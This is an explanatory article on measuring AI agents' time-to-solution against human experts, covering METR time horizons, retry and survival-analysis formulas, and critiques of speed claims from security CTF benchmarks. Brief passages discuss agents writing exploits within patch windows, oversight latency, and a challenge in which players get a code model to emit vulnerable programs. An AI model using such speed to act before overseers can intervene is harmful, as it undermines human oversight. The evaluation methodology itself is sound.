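# Time-to-solution as a measure in comparisons of AI agents and human experts

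## What does time-to-solution measure?

Time-to-solution is the time from receiving a task to producing a correct result. Researchers use it to compare AI agents with each other and with skilled people who do the same work. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to work on a task over many steps, such as opening files, running programs and trying again based on the output. The software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop is called a scaffold. Most evaluations of agents report only a pass rate, which is the share of tasks or attempts that end in a correct result, regardless of how long they took.

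Suppose two agents attempt the same hundred programming tasks and each solves sixty, but one takes ten minutes per task and the other takes ten hours. Both have a pass rate of 60%. An engineer using the faster agent could read a result, correct the instructions and try again many times in a day, but would have to wait until after working hours for the slower agent's first result. The pass rate also doesn't show how either agent's speed compares with a person's. If a skilled programmer takes three hours on such a task, the speed ratio (human time divided by agent time on the same task) is 18 for the faster agent and 0.3 for the slower one.

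In computer security, time-to-solution can decide the outcome because attackers and defenders work on the same flaw at the same time. An exploit is a method or program that uses a software flaw to attack a system. A patch fixes the flaw, and the patch window is the period in which a system stays open to attack because a patch is missing or not installed. If administrators install a patch six hours after a flaw becomes public, an agent that writes the exploit in ten minutes can use it before then, but one that needs ten hours is too late. Much of the evidence on such skills comes from capture-the-flag competitions (CTFs), in which breaking a system reveals a secret string that proves success. CTFs also provide a human baseline called first solve time, which is how long the fastest team took to solve a challenge.

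Speed also matters for supervision, because a faster agent gets more done during the oversight latency, which is the time from an AI system's action until a person or safeguard has noticed it and can stop or reverse it. A threat model, an explicit account of who could cause a harm, by what steps, and what could stop them, therefore needs to include how long actions and responses take as well as what each party is able to do.

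A reported time means little without knowing when the clock started and stopped. Wall-clock time is all the time between start and finish, including waiting and breaks. Active time is the part spent working on the task. A programmer who receives a bug report at nine, sits in meetings until noon and delivers the repair at three has used six hours of wall-clock time and three of active time. Agents also wait, for example for tests to finish or for a busy server to respond. The clock can stop when the agent submits its work or when someone confirms that the work is correct, and the time between the two may be longer than the work itself took.

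### Time, throughput, effort and horizon

People who call an agent "fast" may mean different things. Time-to-solution measures how long a single result takes. Throughput is the number of correct results per hour from all workers or copies together, so doubling the copies can double throughput without producing the first result any sooner. Human effort, in person-hours, is the time people still spend writing instructions, answering questions and checking results. The time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. It measures difficulty, but readers often mistake it for a measure of speed because it is expressed in hours.

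An example with invented figures shows how these can differ. Suppose a skilled engineer repairs a bug in two hours and every attempt to repair it succeeds.

| | Engineer alone | Agent A, one copy | Agent B, twenty copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to one result | 2 hours | 15 minutes | 2 hours |
| Throughput | 0.5 per hour | 4 per hour | 10 per hour |
| Human effort per result | 2 person-hours | 0.5 person-hours | 0.1 person-hours |
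| 50% time horizon | not applicable | 3 hours | 12 hours |

A company that replaces A with B waits eight times as long for its first repair, but it gets two and a half times as many repairs per hour, needs a fifth of the human effort for each, and has an agent that can handle much harder problems. B's speed ratio is 1, meaning it is no faster than the engineer. The company should choose B if it has a backlog of a thousand bugs, but A if its website is down right now. Human effort can also limit the number of repairs. Checking four of A's repairs an hour takes two people, so a company with one checker gets two checked repairs an hour, however quickly A works.

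METR (2026) warned, in a note on the limits of its own time-horizon measure, that doubling an agent's horizon does not double the degree of automation. An agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes more human labour.

### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and security. One short task, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes people about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a trading program to run about thirty times faster on a graphics processor takes eight hours. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times hired professionals took when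 they succeeded.

Then the agents attempt the same tasks, several times each, and a scoring program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Long tasks defeat agents more often than short ones do. To turn that pattern into one number per agent, the researchers fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

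Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and h and β are numbers fitted to each agent. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half whatever the value of β, so h is the 50% time horizon. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gave the horizon at any success level p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). An agent with h of two hours and β of 1 would have an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, and would still solve about a fifth of eight-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap between the two horizons, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

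A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is an average, and an agent's chance of success can differ greatly from one task to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the organisation publishes its results, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also distinguishes long tasks from large collections of short ones. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many workers could split them, which makes completing the whole set a matter of throughput. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense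 only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

### The latest figures

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision with 228 tasks, put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, a little over four months. METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months. At that pace the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold if it doubles every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's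 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the trend holds for work that a program can check, but that models remain weaker on judgment-heavy tasks.

The long end of the scale is the hardest to measure. An evaluator needs tasks that the agent fails in order to locate the point of 50% success, and a strong agent fails few of the available tasks. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the tasks used in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. The table shows what happened as models approached the eight-hour range. Its first four rows come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post by METR researcher Cotra (2026).

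| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

For the first four models, the upper bound of the interval is about three to four times the lower bound. For Opus 4.6 it is more than twelve times, and Cotra wrote that she did not take the specific number literally. GPT-5's entry differs from the 2 hours 17 minutes above mainly because METR had changed the set of tasks. By May 2026, METR had added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

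The November update added much longer tasks, which should help with the shortage of failures. It helps less with a second weakness, which is that the human times for long tasks are mostly estimates. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and Faisal reports that the human times in the new set are mostly estimates too. The "work week" figure therefore combines measured success rates with task lengths that are largely estimated.

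The estimated growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the estimate of any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that lengthens every task by the same factor would raise the whole trend line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which would arise if METR's stronger experts took the harder tasks.

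Doublings of the time horizon represent unequal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted more flexible curves to the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

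How well the figures apply to ordinary work is disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared them with data that OpenAI and Google had published on tasks inside their own companies. Naam found that, at 80% success, the time horizons estimated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These multiples are rough because Naam converted scores from another capability index to get the benchmark estimates. It is plausible that horizons are shorter on internal company tasks, since Kwa and colleagues had already found that agents do worse on messier tasks of the same length.

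### Horizon and running time

The hours in these figures are human time, which is t in the formula. The agent contributes only a record of successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian state that they ignore the time AIs take. If the ten-minute agent and the ten-hour agent from the opening example solved the same tasks, they would have the same horizon. METR's January note describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate.

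An agent's running time affects METR's result only through the limits on each run. METR limits both the time allowed for an attempt, called its time budget, and its use of tokens, which are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. An attempt stopped before success is called a censored attempt, and it shows only that a solution would have taken longer. The limits could shorten a very slow agent's horizon, but speed makes no difference among agents that finish within them.

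METR has published one general statement about speed. In the May 2026 version of its results page, it describes agents as typically "several times faster than humans" on tasks they complete successfully. METR attributes this largely to agents taking fewer actions. They often write a program in one go where a person would build it piece by piece, and they need to look up fewer things. Many agents also produce code faster than a person can.

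METR does not report exact times because they vary greatly with the inference provider (the company whose computers run the model) and the exact agent setup. That is a good reason not to attach a single time to a model's name, but a weaker reason to publish no times at all, since a time would still be informative if the provider and setup were stated. METR gives no range for "several times" and no breakdown by task length. The figure also covers only successful attempts, so it excludes the time agents spend on failed ones.

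## How is speed calculated when attempts fail or run in parallel?

Leaving failed attempts out of a comparison can reverse its result. Suppose an agent solves a task in 25% of its attempts, taking 20 minutes when it succeeds and 60 when it fails. A human expert succeeds 80% of the time, taking 120 minutes when they succeed and 240 when they fail. The agent is six times faster if only successful attempts count. But if each retries until they succeed, the agent fails three times per success and needs 200 minutes on average, while the expert needs 180.

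### Expected time with restarts

Assume that after each failure the worker, agent or human, starts again from scratch with the same chance of success, p. Let S be the average time of a successful attempt, F the average time of a failed one, and E the expected total time until the first success. With probability p the first attempt succeeds and the total is S. Otherwise F minutes have gone and the worker is back at the beginning, with an expected E still to go:

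E = p × S + (1 − p) × (F + E)

Solving for E gives

E = S + ((1 − p) / p) × F

The factor (1 − p)/p is the average number of failures before the first success. E is 20 + 3 × 60 = 200 minutes for the agent and 120 + 0.25 × 240 = 180 minutes for the expert. The speed ratio is 180/200 = 0.9, so the agent is slightly slower.

*COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), which describes how to benchmark optimisation programs, uses the same formula. For real data, it gives a shortcut that divides the total time of all attempts, including failed ones, by the number of successes. A hundred attempts by the agent would take 25 × 20 + 75 × 60 = 5,000 minutes and produce 25 successes, which again gives 200 minutes per success. Anyone can recalculate a published speed ratio this way if it is reported with failure rates and failure times.

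The length of a failed attempt varies too much between agents to guess. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark built from scientific software, an average unsuccessful attempt lasted 48.5 minutes for a Qwen agent and 7.7 minutes for a Haiku agent. At a success rate of 25%, or three failures per success on average, the Qwen agent would lose about 146 minutes to failures for every success and the Haiku agent about 23.

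S and F should also come from the same task. If F comes mostly from hard tasks and S mostly from easy ones, the two together don't describe any real task. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that failed runs of coding agents had between 12.6% and 82.5% more steps than successful ones. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found the same pattern in all 19 of its agents, but also found that task difficulty may explain it, since agents fail more on hard tasks and hard tasks need more steps whatever the outcome. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, the successful agents took more steps than the failing ones.

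Human averages have the same problem. For METR's task lengths, Kwa and colleagues kept 286 of roughly 460 human attempts at one large group of tasks after removing failures and unsuitable runs. They say that this makes the lengths too short, especially on long tasks, where the hired professionals often succeeded less than half the time. They dropped the failures because their payment scheme rewarded people for giving up early and earning money more easily on other tasks, so many failures were poor evidence about the task itself. People who quit can also make F short. On the puzzle games of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the median successful human attempt lasted 8.1 minutes, and the median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes.

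The expected time also depends on when someone stops a failing attempt. Suppose all the agent's successes come at exactly 20 minutes. Stopping every attempt then, instead of letting failures run to 60 minutes, cuts the expected time from 200 minutes to 20 + 3 × 20 = 80, less than half the expert's, even though the agent is no better. Hansen and colleagues warn that results can depend heavily on such stopping rules. A benchmark that imposes a long time budget may therefore make an agent look slower than it would be under an operator who restarts it sooner.

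### How many attempts give 99% confidence?

An expected time is an average, and a user with a deadline may want a time that is almost certainly enough. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 1% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.25, the number of attempts needed is 16.01, or about 16 (17 if rounded up). If only the sixteenth attempt succeeds, the agent runs for 15 × 60 + 20 = 920 minutes, more than 15 hours. The expert needs three attempts, which take at most 600 minutes.

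This formula is best known from the benchmarking of quantum annealers, machines that solve optimisation problems by steering a physical system towards its lowest-energy state. A run takes microseconds and often misses the best answer, so users repeat it. Boixo, Rønnow and colleagues (2013), in *Quantum annealing with more than one hundred qubits*, gave a D-Wave One machine 1,000 random problems of each size and ran each problem 1,000 times. They used the share of successful runs to calculate how many runs would find the best answer with 99% probability. The median problem at the largest size needed three runs of 5 microseconds, or 15 microseconds.

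Researchers who work on annealers call that total the time-to-solution, although it is the time that suffices in 99% of cases rather than the time one result took. *Demonstration of a scaling advantage for a quantum annealer over simulated annealing* (2017) excludes from it the time for programming the machine and reading out the answer, which it says take several times longer than the annealing itself. The equivalent for an agent would be to ignore the time for preparing its computer and checking its work.

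Poli and Yilmaz (2026), in *Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy*, trace this idea to John Koza's 1992 work on genetic programming, in which a computer breeds programs by selection and many runs end without a solution. Koza counted the evaluations needed to succeed with 99% probability and called the result "computational effort". He also looked for the stopping point that minimized this effort, which is the same choice of cut-off as in the example above.

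Poli and Yilmaz caution that the estimate becomes unstable when p is close to 0 or 1. The formula gives 459 attempts for a true success rate of 1% and 228 for 2%, but a small experiment isn't enough to distinguish the two rates. METR runs each agent six times per task. An agent with a 25% chance of success would fail all six attempts about 18% of the time, and its estimated p would then be zero.

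### Parallel copies

Attempts can also run in parallel. If eight copies of the agent start together, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.75^8, or 90%, and in that case the solution arrives within the first 20 minutes. If all eight fail, they restart together at 60 minutes. The restart formula still applies, with 0.90 in place of p, and the expected time falls from 200 minutes to about 27. Total machine time hardly changes, rising from 200 copy-minutes for one copy that keeps restarting to about 213 for eight copies.

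Experts can work in parallel too. Eight of them working separately for 120 minutes, or 16 person-hours in total, would almost certainly produce a solution.

| | Agent | Expert | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempt | 20 min | 120 min | 6 |
| Expected time with restarts | 200 min | 180 min | 0.9 |
| Time that suffices with about 99% probability | 920 min | 600 min | 0.65 |
| Expected time with eight in parallel | 27 min | 120 min | 4.5 |

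All four ratios describe the same agent and the same expert. The last one matters most to someone who can run many copies of the agent. This ratio also shows why a low success rate is weak evidence that an agent is slow. *Constraint Satisfaction Programming for the No-three-in-line Problem* (2026) describes a more extreme case from ordinary computing, a search for ways to place points on a grid so that no three lie on a line. The search ran as 384 independent copies, with a time limit that gave about a 99% chance of at least one solution. By the formula above, each copy needs only about a 1.2% chance of finding a solution within that limit.

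Running extra copies in parallel can't reduce the time below that of a single successful attempt. The agent in the example needs 20 minutes whether it runs as 8 copies or 8,000.

### When retries stop helping

The calculations so far assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, which is far from true of real tasks. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5's results split about evenly into tasks it always, never and sometimes solved. Suppose that it solves each of the "sometimes" tasks half the time. Its overall success rate is then 50%, and the formula gives a 97% chance of solving a task within five attempts. But five attempts would actually solve only 66% of the tasks, and more attempts could never raise that above 67%, because a third are never solved.

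Nguyen and Fithian measured the same effect across METR's data. An agent's runs on the same task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on human task length.

Newer agents also gain less from retries than they would if attempts were independent. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 consecutive programming requests, with eight attempts per chain. GPT-6 Astra completed the chain in 53.2% of attempts. Independent attempts at that rate would complete 99.8% of chains at least once in eight tries, but the agent completed only 63.9%. GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded in fewer attempts (51.1%) but completed more of the chains at least once (77.5%). It is therefore the better choice for a user who can retry.

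*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) suggests another cause, which is that an agent retrying within the same session can still see its failed attempt and may repeat the mistake. One coding agent solved 76.1% of tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. If the attempts were independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three. Yang's model of this "contamination" matches the 81.2% almost exactly, but this is weak support because Yang fitted the model's one free parameter to that figure. Yang's other data suggest that differences between tasks are the cause. An agent that started each attempt without seeing its earlier failures went from 33.2% to only 49.5% in five attempts, while independence predicts 86.7%.

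So the shortfall seems to come mainly from averaging over easy and hopeless tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested METR's data for another kind of dependence, whether runs of the same task agreed more often when METR had started them in the same batch. The test found no clear sign of this, although it would often miss a modest effect. If runs of the same task are roughly independent, the formulas are still usable, provided that p is the success rate on that one task. Boixo and colleagues calculated the repetitions their annealer needed from each problem's own success rate, then reported the median and other percentiles. Their examples of an easy and a hard problem had success rates of 98% and 8%. The average, 53%, would suggest seven runs, but the hard problem needs 56. Tasks that an agent never solves have no expected time, so an evaluator has to report their share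 separately.

A second condition is that someone can recognise success. In a CTF, finding the secret string proves success, so a parallel search can stop as soon as one copy finds it. Software tasks rarely have such a clear test. Cuadron and Gupta asked agents to judge whether finished code was correct, and the agents were right 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. An agent working alone can therefore stop at a wrong answer or discard a right one. If a person has to check each attempt, and a check takes c minutes, the expected time grows by c/p, because there are on average 1/p attempts to check. With 15-minute checks, the agent in the example needs 260 minutes and the expert about 199. Eight copies can also produce eight answers at once for one reviewer to check, which may undo much of the gain from running them in parallel.

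### Attempts that ran out of time

If the agent's failed attempts end at 60 minutes with a wrong answer, more time wouldn't have helped. If they end because the time budget ran out, they are censored attempts, and some might have succeeded at minute 70. *Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (2007) quotes Koza's point that nobody can know whether or when a run stopped in this way would have succeeded. Dropping censored attempts, or recording the time limit as their solution time, makes an agent look faster than it is.

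Medical statisticians face the same difficulty when a study ends before some patients have died or recovered, and their methods apply directly here. A survival curve shows the share of attempts still unsolved at each moment. The Kaplan–Meier method is the standard way to estimate this curve, and it uses each censored attempt for as long as it ran. For example, six attempts at one task might each have a limit of 60 minutes. Three succeed, at 10, 20 and 45 minutes, a server crash ends one at 30 minutes, and two reach the limit unsolved.

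| Minute | Event | Attempts running just before | Share unsolved afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | solved | 6 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 20 | solved | 5 | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
| 30 | server crash | 4 | 67% |
| 45 | solved | 3 | 67% × 2/3 = 44% |
| 60 | budget ends for two attempts | 2 | 44% |

Each time an attempt succeeds, the method multiplies the unsolved share by the fraction of running attempts that did not succeed at that moment. The crash does not lower the unsolved share, but it leaves fewer attempts running, so the success at 45 minutes lowers the share more than it would have without the crash.

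The median is the time at which the share of attempts still unsolved first falls to half or less. In this example, where three of five attempts succeed and two reach the 60-minute limit, the median is 45 minutes, while the average of the three successes is only 25 minutes. Evaluators can calculate the median without guessing how long the two unfinished attempts would have taken, because both had already run longer than 45 minutes. If fewer than half the attempts succeed within the limit, the median can't be calculated, and evaluators can report only that it is longer than 60 minutes. Lower percentiles may still be available.

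The restricted mean time avoids this gap. It is the area under the survival curve up to a chosen cut-off, which equals the average time spent without a solution before that point. For the six attempts and a 60-minute cut-off, it is 10 × 1 + 10 × 0.83 + 25 × 0.67 + 15 × 0.44, or about 42 minutes. It does not measure what happens after the cut-off, and two restricted means are comparable only if they use the same one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports a laboratory trial with beginners, used this measure to compare people with and without AI help. In cell culture, the group with AI help succeeded about six days earlier. Because participants were working on several tasks at once, the paper treats this difference as a sign of general efficiency rather than speed on that one task.

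*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies both tools to agents, but it measures the time until an agent ends an episode by making a claim, and it counts that time in steps rather than the minutes a speed comparison would use.

Kaplan–Meier estimates are valid only if the reason an attempt stopped is unrelated to its chance of success. This is true of a random crash but not of a wrong answer. Suppose three attempts submit wrong answers after five minutes and a fourth succeeds at 20. Treating the three as censored removes them from the count at minute five, so the curve shows every attempt solved by minute 20, when only a quarter were. Wrong answers should instead be counted as unsolved until the end of the time budget.

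Pooling tasks also makes the curve flatten over time, even if each task has a constant chance of success per minute, because the easy tasks are solved first and the hard ones remain. Zhao makes this argument about a related curve from Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which plots agents' success against how long the tasks take humans. Ord's "half-life", like the time horizon, is measured in human task time.

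Flipping the survival curve upside down gives the share solved within any time budget. Two such curves can cross, and then no single speed ratio describes the comparison. In the first example, the agent with restarts has a 44% chance of finishing by minute 100, while the expert has no chance. At minute 120, the expert's chance jumps to 80% while the agent's is still 44%. The agent is therefore the better choice for a deadline of an hour and a half, and the expert is better for a deadline of two hours. RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, similarly compares scores at different time budgets.

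### The fastest team

The first solve time in a CTF is the shortest of many teams' times, so it can be far below a typical one. If each team has probability G(t) of not having solved the challenge by time t, then the probability that none of n independent, equally skilled teams has solved it is G(t)^n. In the simplest case, solve times are exponentially distributed, so a team that hasn't finished has the same chance of finishing in each following minute. If the mean solve time is m, then G(t) = e^(−t/m) and G(t)^n = e^(−nt/m), so the fastest team's time is also exponentially distributed, with mean m/n.

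Suppose 100 teams attempt a challenge that takes a team ten hours on average. The expected time to the first solve is six minutes. An agent that needs one hour would be ten times faster than the average team but ten times slower than the winner.

Six minutes is hard to believe for a ten-hour problem, since even the best team has to read the task and type the solution. *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms* (Truchet, Richoux and Codognet, 2012) shows how a minimum time changes the result for programs whose running time varies by chance. If every team needs at least one hour plus an exponentially distributed time that averages nine hours, the fastest of 100 teams takes on average 1 hour plus 9/100 of an hour, about 65 minutes. The advantage over the average team shrinks from a factor of 100 to about 9, and it can't exceed 10 however many teams take part. In real parallel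 runs on three puzzles, the paper's predictions matched well up to 100 processors and were off by about 20% at up to 256.

Kwa and colleagues found human times to be roughly log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. If one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in time, the fastest of 100 teams typically finishes about 12 times sooner than the median team. The correction depends on the spread of solve times as well as the number of teams, and readers can't determine the spread or how many teams seriously tried if a competition publishes only its first solves. Teams also differ in skill, so the winner is often both strong and lucky, and dividing by the number of teams cannot separate skill from luck. The same selection occurs if an evaluator runs an agent ten times and reports the shortest run.

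## What can make a speed comparison misleading?

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) reported that AI agents solved hard security challenges more than 5,000 times faster than people. The challenges come from Crucible, a capture-the-flag platform where players trick or break AI systems. The authors all work for Dreadnode, the company that runs Crucible. They had twelve models attempt 70 challenges, and all but one model attempted each challenge ten times. They then compared the agents' times, in minutes, with the average times of Crucible's human users, in hours.

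### Calendar time and motivation

The agents that solved "Bear4", one of the easy challenges, took between 0.4 and 1.4 minutes. The human average was 41.6 hours, but 82% of the people who tried the challenge solved it, so it is unlikely to require that much work.

Dawson and colleagues don't say when they started and stopped timing the humans, or whether they counted time overnight. An earlier paper from the same company about the same platform, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), measured the time from each user's first submission to their successful one, "regardless of any breaks or pauses". By this measure, someone who tries a puzzle one Monday, gives up, and solves it in five minutes the next Monday has taken a week.

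*AIRTBench* probably measured time the same way, and if so, a very small number of such users could account for its averages. Bear4 had 148 solvers. If 147 of them took 20 minutes each and the last one came back to solve it after 254 days, the average would be about 41.5 hours, almost exactly the published figure.

Other numbers in the earlier paper fit this explanation. Users who solved a challenge took a median of 22 minutes, yet no challenge had an average below 11 hours. Users who attacked the slowest challenge with programs averaged 7,513 hours, or 313 days, in a data set that covers only 400 days. For people who solved "whatistheflag4" by hand, the time is 3.9 minutes in the text but an average of 321.4 hours in the table. These figures differ by a factor of almost 5,000, about as large as the advantage that *AIRTBench* claims for agents over people. Mulla and colleagues don't explain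 the difference, but the first figure is probably a median and the second a mean.

Counting human solvers' calendar time as working time makes the agent look faster by comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved bear4 in 0.6 minutes and succeeded in all ten runs, so failed attempts don't affect its result. It was 4,160 times as fast as the published human average, but about 37 times as fast if a typical solver needed 22 minutes, the platform's median.

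The remedy is to measure active time and to report the median as well as the mean. Crucible's logs would allow a rough estimate of active time. Mulla and colleagues had already grouped each user's submissions into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than five minutes. The total length of a user's sessions would be a minimum for active time, because it would leave out any thinking away from the keyboard and any work before the first submission, such as writing an attack program.

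Weak incentives also lengthen human times. Crucible is free and open to anyone. Half of its users tried no more than two challenges, and 41% never solved one. Many of them were presumably curious visitors with no reason to hurry, while the agents were told to continue until they found the answer or reached 100 steps. A fairer baseline would pay people for correct results and for speed. METR gave its hired professionals bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times.

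### Retries missing from the agent's time

"Turtle" is the only challenge rated "hard" in the *AIRTBench* table of solve times, so the claim of a 5,000-fold speed advantage presumably rests on it. The player has to get a code-writing model to produce a program with a particular security flaw. Only 4 of 69 human users managed this, in an average of 1,296.5 hours, or 54 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it in 8.9 minutes, about 8,700 times as fast.

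But Claude succeeded in only one of its ten runs on turtle, so the restart formula adds the time of nine failed runs to each success. Dawson and colleagues don't report how long the failed runs took, but they do report that, across all challenges, Claude's failed runs used 5.75 times as many tokens as its successful ones. If the failed runs on turtle also lasted 5.75 times as long as the successful run, which took 8.9 minutes, each took about 51 minutes, and the expected time is 8.9 + 9 × 51.2, or about 470 minutes.

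| Agent time counted | Minutes per success | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Successful run only | 8.9 | about 8,700 |
| With nine failures, each as long as the success | 89 | about 870 |
| With nine failures, each 5.75 times as long | 470 | about 166 |

The last row is an illustration that depends on the token assumption, which may be too pessimistic. Claude's runs on turtle cost $4.93 on average, while its failed runs across all challenges cost $11.92, so its failures on turtle were probably shorter than usual.

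The success rate is even less certain. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 0.25% to 45%. Under the same assumption about failed runs, that range gives speed ratios from about 4 to 1,070.

All of these ratios still use the 54 days of human time. If the people who solved turtle had actually worked on it for ten hours each, the agent, at 470 minutes, would be only 1.3 times as fast. Counting the 65 users who failed would raise the ratio again, but nobody can calculate by how much from the published data. The agent may well be much faster than people at this challenge, but the evidence for a factor in the thousands is very weak.

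Leaving out retries can also produce misleading rankings among agents. Llama 4, a small open model, solved the turtle task once in ten runs, in 0.3 minutes. By that measure, it was about 259,000 times faster than people and 30 times faster than Claude. Yet across the whole benchmark it succeeded in only 7 of 700 runs, compared with 328 for Claude. Evaluators can prevent this by publishing the duration of every attempt, including failures.

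### The fastest person, or the first to try

A human average is only one possible baseline. *CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) compared agents using a security scaffold with the fastest person on each of 54 challenges, and reported that the agents were 11 times faster overall and 156 times cheaper. Nine of the paper's thirteen authors work for Alias Robotics, the company that developed the scaffold.

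The fastest human time should be hard to beat only if many competitors start at once and try seriously. Many of the paper's challenges come from Hack The Box, an online training platform that records the first person to solve each task. The first solve of SpookyPass, a puzzle rated "very easy", took almost five days. Two forensics puzzles with the same rating have first-solve times of 55 hours 22 minutes and 55 hours 21 minutes. Such similar times are unlikely to reflect two days of work on each puzzle. More likely, nobody attempted either until about 55 hours after the clock started. Another very easy forensics puzzle has a human time of ten seconds, which is barely enough time to read the question.

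These outliers matter because Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues calculated their overall figure by dividing total human time by total agent time, so a few very long times can determine the result. SpookyPass and the two forensics puzzles account for 64% of the total human time. The robotics category accounts for another 24%. Its human time is listed as exactly 84 hours, which may be an estimate because it is such a round number.

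| Challenges included | Human time | Agent time | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 54 | 355 hours | 31 hours | 11 |
| Without the three very easy puzzles | 128 hours | 31 hours | 4.1 |
| Also without robotics | 44 hours | 31 hours | 1.4 |

The paper lists both times for each of 29 Hack The Box tasks, with a median speed ratio of about 1.5. Eighteen of the tasks are short puzzles, on which the agent usually won. The other eleven are "machines", whole computers that the player has to break into, and the agent was slower than the fastest human on ten of them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues concluded that people compete much harder on the machines, which makes them the more realistic test.

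Using the first human solve time as a baseline can mislead in either direction. If a puzzle was neglected, that time includes days when nobody was working on it, which makes the agent look faster than it is. The first person to solve a popular machine is exceptionally fast, so an agent that takes longer may still be faster than a typical professional. Reporting how many people tried, when they started and how long the median solver took would let readers tell these cases apart.

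*Cybench* (2024), a set of capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, uses first solve time, the time taken by the fastest human team, to measure difficulty instead of speed. Agents at the time could solve tasks with first solve times of up to 11 minutes, while the hardest task had taken the fastest team 24 hours and 54 minutes. The fastest teams were much faster than ordinary teams, but this has little effect on the ranking of tasks by difficulty if the gap was similar on every task. However, a speed comparison based on first solve times would understate how fast agents are relative to ordinary teams.

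### Picking winners and adding copies

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also selected among the agent's results. They scored CAI on a single attempt per challenge, with at most 100 calls to the model, but for each challenge they reported only the best-performing combination of model and agent design. Their totals add up completion times, so they leave out the time that weaker combinations spent failing. In a separate test on 23 of the challenges with one simple agent design, the best model solved 19 and the weakest solved 8. Selecting the best combination after the test makes the agent look faster than it would be for a user, who can't know in advance which combination will do best. An evaluator can avoid this by fixing the model and agent design before the test, or by counting the time of every combination tried.

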